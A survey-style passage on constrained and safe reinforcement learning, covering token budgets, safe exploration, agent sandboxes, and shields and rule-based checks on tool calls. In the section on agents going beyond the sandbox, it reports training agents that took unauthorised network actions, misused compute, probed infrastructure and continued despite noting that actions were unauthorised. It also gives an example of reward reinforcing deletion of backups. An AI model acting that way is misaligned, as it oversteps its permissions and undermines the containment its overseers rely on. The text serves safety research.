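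Yu and colleagues adapted RS-GRPO to diffusion language models, which start with masked text and reveal several tokens at a time, in any order within a block. Their version, StepRS-GRPO, varies β with how much of the current block is still masked. On the four-billion-parameter SDAR-4B, β falls from 1.5 for a fully masked block towards 0.75 as tokens are revealed, so the weights are most risk-seeking for early choices, when the most options remain open.

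On two editions of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, StepRS-GRPO raised SDAR-4B's pass@1 by 1.2 and 1.9 points over GRPO without the standard-deviation step, and its pass@64 by 8.9 and 10.0 points. Most of this gain came from risk-seeking itself, since the schedule added at most 0.5 points to pass@1 and 2.2 to pass@64 over a constant β of 1.5. Each of these differences is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, and they are hard to trust because Yu and colleagues used the evaluation results to choose their checkpoints and schedules.

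### A budget for tokens

Researchers also use constrained methods to limit response length. Models trained to reason often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and every token adds time and expense. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats length as the cost in a CMDP and maximises expected reward subject to E[L] ≤ B, where L is the number of tokens in a response and B is the budget.

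The textbook Lagrangian method would subtract λ(L − B)/B from the reward. When Liu and colleagues tried this, the model collapsed early in training into extremely short, useless answers, because the penalty pays for every token saved, even far below the budget. LACONIC instead penalises only the excess, max((L − B)/B, 0). After each batch it sets

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1),

where L̄ is the batch's average length and η a step size, and keeps λ between zero and a ceiling. The ceiling ensures that a long correct answer still scores higher than a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the longest correct answer has a cost of 1, so λ has to stay below 1.

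RePO also ignores how far a response is below the limit, but its multiplier can never fall. LACONIC's multiplier can fall because its update uses the true average length, in which short answers offset long ones. Peng and colleagues called this offsetting "safety compensation" and identified it as a flaw when the constraint is on harm. Developers want it when the constraint is on length, because the model can then use tokens saved on simple arithmetic for an olympiad problem.

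The table shows results for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 |
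| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

LACONIC shortened two models' answers by 52% and 71%, and their accuracy fell by 0.8 and 2.1 points. Not all of the shortening comes from the constraint, since plain GRPO, with no length penalty, shortened the second model's answers by 51%. Training limited every response to about 4,000 tokens, whereas the test allowed 32,000. Average length stayed near the budget on the training problems, but both LACONIC models exceeded their budgets on the benchmarks, and the second used almost twice its budget.

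### A limit on every answer

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, reject a limit on expected cost as too loose for strict requirements. They use no multiplier and reward an answer only if it is correct and within the length limit, so short answers cannot offset ones that are too long.

A tight limit makes this reward very sparse, because a model that usually writes 140 tokens will almost never produce a correct answer in five. Their curriculum therefore starts each problem with a loose limit and tightens it as the model learns to write less. It sets the limit to the tightest one at which the model's recent attempts would still have earned an average reward of at least 0.5, but never goes below the final limit. In a simplified problem, where only one path through a binary tree of depth H meets the final limit, they proved that the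 curriculum needs a number of attempts proportional to H³, compared with 2ᴴ for training under the final limit from the start.

The curriculum was tested on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a laptop. Average answer length fell from 138 tokens to 3, and response time from 7.5 seconds to 0.6. Accuracy fell from 77% to 74%, whereas training under the final limit from the start gave 61%. The same model reached 91% when trained without a length limit, so the limit reduced accuracy by more than the drop from 77% to 74% suggests.

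### Spending by agents

An agent spends money on calls to models and tools as well as on its own tokens. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, reverse the usual roles by minimising cost subject to a constraint on reliability. A cheap model and GPT-4o both propose answers to a question. A small neural network, the only part that is trained, then decides whether to accept one of them or run another round, up to four in total.

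The network can keep several options and return a set of answers. The set must contain the correct answer with probability at least 0.9 if any sequence of choices could have produced that answer. Training uses an adapted form of constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, adjusts how readily the network keeps an option to hold the success rate at the target.

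On 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the method cost 6.6 cents and met the constraint 90.2% of the time. The cost was 7.8 cents for CPO with the conformal step added only after training, and 9.2 cents for a rule with fixed uncertainty thresholds. Si and colleagues report savings of up to 30% over other cost-aware methods. "Reliable" has a weak meaning here, since the cheapest version returned an average of 2.35 answers per question and left the user to choose among them.

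Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train the language model itself. Their agents, Qwen3.5 models with four and nine billion parameters, operate simulated phone and web apps by writing code. The prompt states a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens, and the agent sees after every turn how much remains. For each training budget b there is a separate constraint,

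Pr(spending > b) ≤ δ,

so that thrift under generous budgets cannot make up for overspending under tight ones. Each budget has its own multiplier, which changes by a step size times (p̂_b − δ), where p̂_b is the share of attempts in the batch that overspent. Because the multiplier has a cap, the target rate is not guaranteed.

If all attempts in a group exceed the budget, subtracting the group mean cancels this learned penalty, so the penalty alone gives the agent no signal about which attempt came closest to the budget. A variant called Dual therefore adds a second penalty that grows with the excess. The training algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation, which preserves the size of these differences between attempts.

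Lamb and colleagues compared the methods by the share of tasks solved within budget. Averaged over budgets and test settings, Dual was 2.9 percentage points behind the best method for each budget, and the learned penalty alone was 7.5 points behind. A simple gate, which gives a reward of 1 for success within budget and 0 otherwise, was 3.3 points behind. Most comparisons used a single training run, so the small difference between Dual and the gate may not be meaningful. No method always kept to the budget, so a strict budget still needs an external cutoff.

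### Why tokens may be easier than harm

None of these papers tests why methods from risk-sensitive and constrained reinforcement learning work for length and spending, so any explanation is an inference. One plausible explanation is that the cost is easy to measure. A program can count tokens and tool calls exactly, whereas a learned cost model makes errors that a policy can exploit. Also, two answers of 1,000 tokens cost about as much as one of 2,000, so the average is the right summary of token costs, though it often isn't for harm.

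Budget violations are also common enough to learn from. DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged more than twice its budget before training, so almost any batch would include violations, whereas most batches contain no example of a very rare harm. Violations during training also harm nobody, so agents can be allowed to exceed the budget, which few people would accept for a robot near a person. Lamb and colleagues found that letting agents finish over budget and then withholding the reward worked better than stopping them at the limit, which averaged 7.6 points behind the best method.

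Finally, developers already report figures that show the benefits. They can detect a ten-point rise in pass@64 with a 30-problem test, and a halving of length by averaging over a few hundred answers, but neither measurement would show that catastrophic answers had become ten times rarer.

Some evidence counts against this. Safe RLHF applied a cost limit to harmfulness in 2023, before any of these papers appeared, so the first transfer did not require an exact cost. An exact cost was not sufficient either, since the textbook Lagrangian penalty made LACONIC's model collapse even though the token counts were exact. The gate's strong results also suggest that a budget can work without the learned multiplier that distinguishes the constrained method from an ordinary penalty. Lamb and colleagues report that the developers of some frontier models control length with fixed linear penalties or step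 functions. The group's own experiments, like those on LACONIC and RS-GRPO, used models with at most nine billion parameters, so the learned versions are at the third grade of carry-over, the same as Safe RLHF.

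## Safe exploration, and sandboxes in the training of agents

Safe exploration is the problem of limiting harm during learning. It is difficult because a reinforcement learning agent normally learns what an action does by trying it. The harm can be permanent, unlike that of overspending a token budget. A Mars rover that tips over while learning ends its mission, however good its final policy would have been.

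The ε-greedy rule, a simple and long-used way to explore, illustrates the difficulty. The agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Suppose that ε is 0.01, that the best route runs along a cliff for ten steps, and that one of the four possible actions at each step is fatal. The chance of a fall is then 0.25% per step and about 2.5% per episode. Even a rover that knew the best route from the start would fall about 25 times in 1,000 simulated episodes, and outside simulation the first fall would destroy it.

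A penalty, a cost limit or a CVaR objective can teach an agent to avoid failures, but the agent normally learns this by failing. To avoid even the first failure, it needs knowledge from another source. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed without such knowledge, because nobody could then certify any policy as safe. The main solutions differ in the prior knowledge they require.

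### Staying where return is possible

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) defined safety as the ability to return. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over possible environments, such as the possible slopes of terrain photographed by satellite. It may follow an exploratory plan only if its probability of being able to return afterwards meets a chosen threshold. This keeps a rover out of a crater whose walls are too steep to climb. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard, so exact solutions are impractical for large problems, and the algorithm instead searches a smaller set of plans that all meet the condition.

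The method does not require a list of dangerous states, but it does require a realistic distribution over environments. It also counts any path as safe if the agent can return from it, so a delivery robot that knocks someone over but can still drive home would count as safe.

### Expanding a known safe area

Matteo Turchetta and colleagues (2016) let the agent start in a small area that it knows to be safe and use measurements there to judge whether nearby places are safe too. In this small example grid, each number is a cell's steepness, and a rover must never enter a cell steeper than 5.

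| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 (start) | 2 | 4 |
| Centre | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Bottom | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The rover can move up, down, left or right. It learns how steep a cell is only when it gets there, but it knows in advance that the steepness of neighbouring cells differs by at most 3.

1. The starting cell measures 1, so its neighbours can be no steeper than 4. The rover may enter the top middle and centre left cells.
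2. Both measure 2, so their neighbours can be no steeper than 5. The top right, centre and bottom left cells are now safe to enter.
3. The bottom left cell measures 1, which makes the bottom middle cell safe too.
4. The top right, centre and bottom middle cells measure 4, 5 and 3. The best available bounds for the two remaining cells are 7 for centre right and 6 for bottom right, so the rover stops expanding.

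The agent has visited seven of the nine cells and never entered the dangerous one. It will also never visit the bottom right cell, which is safe, because it cannot certify that cell as safe. It would therefore miss any reward there.

The safety guarantee depends on the assumption about neighbours. If the designer had assumed a maximum difference of 1, the first measurement alone would have been enough to certify the whole grid as safe, including the cell with a steepness of 7.

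Turchetta and colleagues replaced the fixed bound with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each unvisited place a predicted value and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is smaller near past measurements. With a margin of three standard deviations, the rover may enter a cell with a prediction of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because the upper bound is 4.5. If the standard deviation is 1, the bound is 6 and the cell is off limits. The rover must also have a safe route to each new place and back. The method requires a safe starting area, knowledge of where the agent's actions lead, and a rough estimate of how smoothly danger varies.

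### Expanding a set of policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to policies instead of places, and the agent does not need to know where its actions lead. The agent learns a model of the environment from experience and keeps track of every model that is plausible given the data. A policy counts as safe only if its expected cost is at most the limit d even under the worst plausible model.

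At first the agent ignores the task and chooses the safe policy that passes through the most uncertain situations. The resulting data rule out some models, so the worst case improves and more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to certify a better policy.

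Yarden As and colleagues proved that, with a high probability chosen in advance, the agent's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that after finitely many episodes its policy is close to the best it can reach by gradually expanding the set of policies known to be safe. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, reliable uncertainty estimates and at least one initial policy known to be safe, which could come from a simulator or from demonstrations. Because the limit applies to expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

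In simulations with a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that relied on the model's average prediction and an algorithm that explored without regard to safety both incurred costs. Because of its caution, the safe version had a lower final reward than either of them.

For harder tasks with camera images, *ACTSAFE* replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. A network with random initial weights cannot distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones, so every method in the comparison first trained for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. *ACTSAFE* then violated the limit much less than its competitors in Safety Gym, though one of them earned slightly more reward. These initial steps made up less than 5% of all the data, but a developer would still need somewhere harmless to run them.

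Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, so practical versions of *ACTSAFE* approximate it. Vignola and colleagues instead draw models at random and require each policy to meet a slightly tighter limit under all of them. If each draw has a 1% chance of being close enough to the real environment, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one such model. The general safety proof can require far more models, but far fewer were enough in the experiments.

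Their agent also doesn't need a separate exploration phase. It maximises reward from the start, provided that each episode is expected to yield a minimum amount of new information. Exploration ends when no safe policy is expected to yield that much. On the pendulum, the agent found a good policy faster than *ACTSAFE* with three or five episodes of pure exploration. It stayed within the safety limit throughout training on both the pendulum and the cart, while a version that checked safety only under the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

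Vignola and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions. The agent began with a policy and a model learned from earlier drives, then improved its reward while keeping the cost within the limit. A version that used only the average cost prediction had higher costs. The three runs show that the approach can work on hardware but give little evidence about rare failures.

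The proof of near-optimal performance covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. A better policy may be just as safe but cut off from the starting policies by unsafe ones, like the bottom right cell in the grid.

### A limit at every step

A single violation may destroy a planetary rover, so a limit on expected cost suits it poorly. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the cost of every step to stay below a limit, including during training. Their method, MASE, estimates the cost of each available action and adds a margin for uncertainty. With a limit of 0.5, an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 is allowed if the margin is 0.15 but not if it is 0.25.

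If no action qualifies, the agent makes an emergency stop and starts a new episode. It also receives a penalty for the action that led to the dead end. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest margin among the available actions. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 points at a margin of 0.5 and 20 points at a margin of 0.05. A large margin means the stop may have been unnecessary, so the agent should not learn too much from it.

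If the margins are correct with probability 1 − δ, MASE stays within the limit throughout training with at least that probability. It can also handle a limit on total cost by treating the remaining budget as the limit for the next step. Wachi and colleagues tested this on two Safety Gym tasks with a total limit of 20 per episode. MASE stayed within the limit in every episode of all five runs. Constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian version of TRPO both exceeded it repeatedly, even after training had settled, though these methods are designed to control only the average. Saute RL, which like MASE is designed to keep every episode within the limit, was much safer than those two but exceeded the limit in some episodes.

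MASE ended with a lower reward than the other methods, perhaps because frequent emergency stops prevented the agent from exploring further. It also relies on the strong assumption that an emergency stop works from any state and returns the agent to a safe start. A wheeled robot in a laboratory can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

### Learned critics and human supervisors

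A safety critic is a network that predicts how likely an action is to lead to a violation later. In one arrangement, the ordinary policy acts until the predicted risk rises above a threshold, and then a separate recovery policy takes over. Neither policy needs the environment's rules in advance, but the critic needs examples of danger, which usually come from a simulator or supervised trials. It can be wrong about dangers that those examples do not cover. Critic-based methods have strong experimental results, according to As and colleagues, who note that some have worked on real hardware.

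William Saunders and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. The person's decisions then trained a classifier, which took over the blocking. The method prevented every catastrophe without slowing the agent's learning when catastrophes were easy to recognise, but the classifier missed some that were harder to recognise, and the agent found situations that fooled it. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that more complex environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. Shields avoid much of that labour by applying a stated safety rule automatically.

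### Counting violations

Researchers often report the average cost per step over all of training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that this average treats many brief violations like a few long ones. In their example, two trajectories have similar total costs, but one stays in the forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They consider the short visits less harmful and more useful for learning, because the agent sees more of the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

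Their measure takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each trajectory, divides it by the trajectory's length, and records the highest value in each batch. It then averages these values separately for the early, middle and late parts of training, so that safe behaviour late in training doesn't obscure unsafe behaviour early on. An optional version averages only the worst batches, as CVaR does.

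This is an improvement where harm grows with time spent in danger, as with overheating or speeding, but it is misleading where a single step is fatal. An episode with one fatal step in the 50-step test environment would score 0.02, the lowest value possible for an unsafe episode. A plain count of fatal steps is more informative there.

### Sandboxes for language-model agents

A language-model agent explores by sampling. It attempts the same task many times, and because the model chooses its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Some contain commands that would do damage on a real computer. Developers usually let these commands run, but in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that they can delete afterwards.

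*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source agent called ROME, describes a system that runs each task in its own sandbox, so an agent that crashes or destroys its files does not affect other tasks on the same machine. Separate rules restrict each sandbox's network access. The system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. After each attempt, automatic tests check the result and determine the reward.

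A sandbox makes every action an agent takes reversible, as long as the effects stay inside it. It works like the emergency stop in MASE, except that it can undo damage already done. The developer needs no safe starting policy and no estimate of how dangerous an untested command is. If the agent deletes every file, the developer loses only a little computing time, so the agent can be allowed to explore very widely.

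But the agent learns nothing from harm inside the sandbox unless the reward reflects it. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. In 10% of its attempts, it deletes the user's backups to free up disk space. These attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, so the average reward is 0.51. With the usual GRPO normalisation, attempts that delete the backups have an average advantage of about +0.18, and the others about −0.02. Training therefore makes the deletion more common, even though the sandbox contained it every time. A penalty of more than 0.1 for deleting backups would reverse this, but somebody has to anticipate the deletion and write a check that detects it.

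Discarding bad attempts prevents an agent from being rewarded for them by accident but, unlike a penalty, does not train the agent to avoid them. *Let It Flow*, for example, describes a filter that removes attempts with unreliable rewards, including those with repeated invalid tool calls.

A sandbox also leaves out the people and services that an agent could harm after release. ROME's training excluded tasks that relied on unstable external services, because these made the rewards unreliable. This makes sense for learning to program, but an agent trained only on isolated tasks gets little practice in recognising that a system belongs to someone else.

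### Training a robot inside predicted video

*SafeDojo* (2026) also moves exploration into an artificial environment, but it scores harm separately and sets a limit on it. It trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The environment is a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see if the robot made a given movement.

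For each situation, the policy proposes 16 trajectories, and the world model predicts a video of each. One network estimates from the video whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at every step, and the cost of a trajectory is the average over its 16 riskiest steps. The policy is then trained through Constrained GRPO, with reward and cost standardised separately, and a Lagrange multiplier steers the average cost towards a limit of 0.2. The cost therefore reflects the worst part of each trajectory, but the limit applies to the average over trajectories.

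The robot does not move during this stage, so it has no accidents. The data on accidents comes from an ordinary simulator, which supplied 750 trajectories with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks. For tests on a real robot arm, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones.

The table shows the results in simulation. In the nearby condition, obstacles stand close to the target object, as they did in training. In the distant condition, they stand farther away but in the robot's path.

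| Method | Nearby: success | Nearby: success without collision | Distant: success | Distant: success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA, cost limit without a world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| WMPO, world model without a cost limit | 60.6% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
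| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo succeeded without a collision about eight percentage points more often than the best alternative when obstacles were nearby, and about as often as SafeVLA when they were distant. On a real robot arm, it completed 76% of attempts, and 70% without a collision, the best averages in a small test. These results are the third grade of carry-over (published experiments), but for robot policies rather than chatbots or coding agents.

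The cost limit's contribution is less certain. In a test on a single task, collision-free success fell from 48% to 38% when the collision estimate was removed, but only to 46% when a fixed multiplier replaced the adjustable one. The multiplier's starting value mattered more. Collision-free success was 38% with a value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training had only 20 to 100 updates, which gave the multiplier little time to adjust from a poor starting value.

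Meeting the cost limit in predicted video also does not show that the robot meets it in reality. At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the permitted 0.2. Yet in the simulator, 11% of episodes with nearby obstacles completed the task unsafely, so at least that many involved a collision. *SafeDojo* cautions that the predicted cost is only a stand-in for the original constraint, and that errors in the video accumulate over long movements. A coding sandbox avoids this problem because it runs commands on real software, but it usually lacks a cost score like SafeDojo's.

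### When agents go beyond the sandbox

Containment can also fail. OpenAI and the Alibaba-affiliated ROME team each reported that agents had acted beyond their intended limits in connection with reinforcement learning.

*Let It Flow* reports that, during training, ROME's agents took unauthorised actions on the network and used computing capacity for purposes unrelated to their tasks. These actions were neither requested in the task instructions nor needed to complete the tasks. The company's security monitoring detected them. The training curves had looked normal, as one would expect if the reward measured only task success.

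The team then sorted the problems it found in its logs into categories such as security and controllability. It built tasks with hidden opportunities for unsafe behaviour, and produced example solutions that avoided this behaviour, for use in both imitation and reinforcement learning. These examples show an agent what to do, but they do not set a limit on expected cost.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that, in training runs in May and June 2026, agents communicated with one another and reached the internet in settings where neither was allowed. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent over one run, and training reinforced them. The intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came in July, during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says that what the main model involved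 had learned in training may have contributed to the intrusion, though the evidence for this is only suggestive.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It introduced stricter isolation and now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

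OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. These graders address the gap in the backup example because they let the agent's conduct inside the sandbox affect its reward. OpenAI describes them as rewards and mentions no separate cost or numerical limit.

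### Do capable agents still need safe exploration?

In 2019, alignment researchers debated whether safe exploration would remain a distinct problem as agents became more capable. The argument that the problem would change was based on how agents explore. Under a rule such as ε-greedy, exploration is random and separate from the policy. If the policy is safe without random exploration, a designer only has to ensure the environment can tolerate random actions on average, which is ordinary engineering. In newer methods, a single learned policy both explores and pursues the reward, so the designer can no longer check the two separately.

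Good exploration also depends on the goal, because an agent has to judge whether information is worth the effort and risk of gathering it. A sufficiently capable agent would explore as a means to its goal and would avoid accidents that set it back, so avoiding traps would be part of its general competence. But such an agent gathers information to pursue the goal it has already learned, and has no reason to find out whether that goal is the one its designer intended. Suppose that training always placed a green arrow at the exit of a maze, and the agent learned to seek the arrow instead of the exit. In a larger maze where the two are in different places, better exploration will help it find the arrow but will not lead it to test which one the designer meant.

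A critic replied that this argument mixed up two processes. The training algorithm, which people design, handles exploration across episodes, while the policy handles exploration within an episode. An agent that maximises the reward of each episode has no reason to explore for the benefit of later ones. Safe exploration usually means making no mistakes even by accident, so a random rule that sometimes sends the agent off a cliff is unsafe. Pursuing the wrong goal is a separate problem and should have its own name. The critic added that an agent needs external restraints on exploration only if it cannot weigh the value of information correctly, and that people can sometimes supply the information instead.

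The proponent of the original argument accepted the distinction between the two processes, but pointed out that it becomes less clear when an agent keeps learning after release. It may also be hard to give an agent the right uncertainty about its goal, and without that uncertainty the agent cannot value information correctly.

Language-model agents fit parts of both accounts. They have no separate exploration rule, since their varied attempts come from the policy's own probabilities. In the July evaluations, some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorised and then continued. Neither more knowledge of the consequences nor a method that only steers agents away from unknown dangers would have prevented that. But OpenAI also reports that sustained activity by its agents crashed an internal service. No task called for that, and it looks like an accident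 of the older kind, caused by agents capable enough to find previously unknown security flaws.

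## Shielding: blocking unsafe actions, from robots to language-model agents

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions using rules that the designer specifies in advance. It can therefore prevent a disaster that has never occurred in training, which a cost limit or a CVaR objective generally cannot do, but it gives no protection against a disaster that its rules don't cover.

Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their method builds a shield from a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can respond, without needing rewards or probabilities.

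### From a rule to a shield

A smaller version of their water tank example is enough to show each step. Suppose a tank holds 10 litres and must never be completely empty or full. At every time step, the agent sets a valve to open or closed. To protect the valve, each new setting must last at least three time steps.

1. Write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", the rule for the level is G(0 < level < 10). The rule for opening the valve is G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)), and a mirror-image formula covers closing it.
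2. Turn the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events and remembers only what the rule requires. Here it remembers the valve's setting and whether that setting must last two more steps, one more or none. It enters a failure state if the valve moves too early or the level reaches 0 or 10.
3. Build an abstract model that lists what the environment can do. With the valve open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres per step. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 or 1.
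4. Combine the automaton and the model into a game. The agent chooses a valve setting, and the environment then chooses any change that the model allows. The agent loses if the automaton enters the failure state.
5. Find the winning states, from which the agent can avoid failure forever whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all states except failure. It removes a state if every available action could lead to failure or to a state already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes.
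6. In each winning state, permit only the actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

Suppose the valve has just opened and must stay open. At 8 or 9 litres, the next step could fill the tank, so the algorithm removes these states in the first round. At 6 or 7 litres with two more steps to go, the next step cannot fill the tank, but it could raise the level to 8 or 9 with one step to go. The algorithm therefore removes these states in the second round. When the valve is free to move, the finished shield permits the following actions:

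| Level (litres) | Valve now closed | Valve now open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open it | Leave it open |
| 2–3 | Either | Leave it open |
| 4–7 | Leave it closed | Either |
| 8–9 | Leave it closed | Close it |

The game matters most when danger is several steps away. If the agent opens the valve at 4 litres, the tank can't overflow in the next two steps, but it can in the third. A controller that checked only one step ahead would allow the valve to open, and by the time it detected the danger, the three-step rule would prevent it from closing the valve.

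This shield keeps any policy safe, even an untrained one, as long as the model covers everything the real tank can do. If a burst pipe could add 3 litres per step, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 3 litres, which could cause an overflow.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues described two places for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. With the valve open at 8 litres, the list contains only "close". A post-posed shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. If the agent chooses to leave the valve open, the shield closes it.

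A preemptive shield works only if the agent can restrict its choice to the shield's list of safe actions. A post-posed shield works with any agent, but the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a correction. If the agent credits its own proposal with the reward that followed, it learns that proposing to leave the valve open at 8 litres does no harm, which is true only while the shield is in place. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also considered a penalty for the rejected proposal.

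### Probabilistic shields

Winning the game requires avoiding violations under every possible response of the environment, however unlikely. If every action carries some risk, there are no winning states and the shield cannot permit any action. Nils Jansen and colleagues (2020) proposed probabilistic shields for such cases. For each action, the shield uses a probabilistic model to calculate the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. A simpler variant blocks any action whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

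Suppose the tank is equally likely to gain 0, 1 or 2 litres at each step while the valve is open. Opening the valve when the tank holds 4 litres causes an overflow within three steps with probability (1/3)³, or 3.7%, so a shield with a 5% threshold permits it. An agent that did this 100 times would have a 98% chance of at least one overflow. To keep the risk over a whole episode below a given limit, a designer can divide that limit by the number of decisions, but this makes the threshold very strict in long episodes.

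### Safety filters and lost performance

Robots have continuous positions and speeds, which are hard to reduce to a short list of states. Control engineers instead use safety filters, which monitor and correct actions in the original state space. Some simulate the next few seconds before each action, and others slow the robot as it approaches the edge of a known safe region. Reachability methods calculate the largest region in which the robot can always stay safe.

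*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the reward that the agent can eventually reach, although many researchers had expected safety filters to hinder learning and lower the final reward. A perfect filter replaces an action only if the action could take the agent out of the safe region, which is the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever without failure. This region is the continuous counterpart of the winning states.

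The theorem makes three claims:

- The agent never leaves the safe region during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place.
- A policy that comes within ε of the best possible return under the filter is also within ε of the best policy that never fails, provided that the same filter stays on after training.

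In this argument, the filter is part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The filter doesn't change a policy that takes only safe actions, so every safe policy remains available. It corrects every other policy into a safe one, so the filtered agent cannot do better than the best safe policy.

The proof assumes that each episode starts in the safe region, that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter stay the same over time, and that a perfect filter exists. An overcautious filter can reduce the achievable return. For example, a filter that let the agent open the tank's valve only at 1 litre would be safe but would rule out policies that open it at 3. The theorem does not guarantee fast learning, and it compares the result only with policies that never fail. If a filter blocked policy B's rare disaster and left only policy A, the agent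 would earn 10 rather than 10.19.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium, using five random seeds. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls in one task, and drive fast around a circle inside a walled square in the other. Both filters relied on a learned fallback policy. One used a neural network to judge whether the current state and action were safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and permitted the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop.

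The simulation-based filter allowed no violations while the agent learned either task. The neural-network filter allowed some, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation (CPO) or an ordinary algorithm that ended the episode after each violation. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final return of these alternatives. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation-based filter also learned faster and achieved a higher return, perhaps because the filter kept the car from wasting time on crashes.

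These counts exclude the filters' earlier training in a simulator. The walls and pillars also stayed in fixed positions, and a stationary car was always safe. Few environments for language-model agents are as easy to simulate.

### Rules for tool-using agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. It names a tool, such as "issue refund", and fills in arguments, such as an order number and an amount. A program between the model and its tools can therefore inspect each call before it runs.

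*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, one rule stops it unless the target is on a list of objects that may get wet. Other responses ask the user for confirmation, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 attempts, or 79%. They flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent's code did not contain the relevant risk, and 91% of attempts in the other categories. Among those others, the rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing, and flagged only 3 of 25 attempts. The researchers judged 58 of all the flagged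 programs harmless and let them run.

In simulated household tasks, the agent without AgentSpec carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With AgentSpec it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agent's whole run took 10 to 25 seconds.

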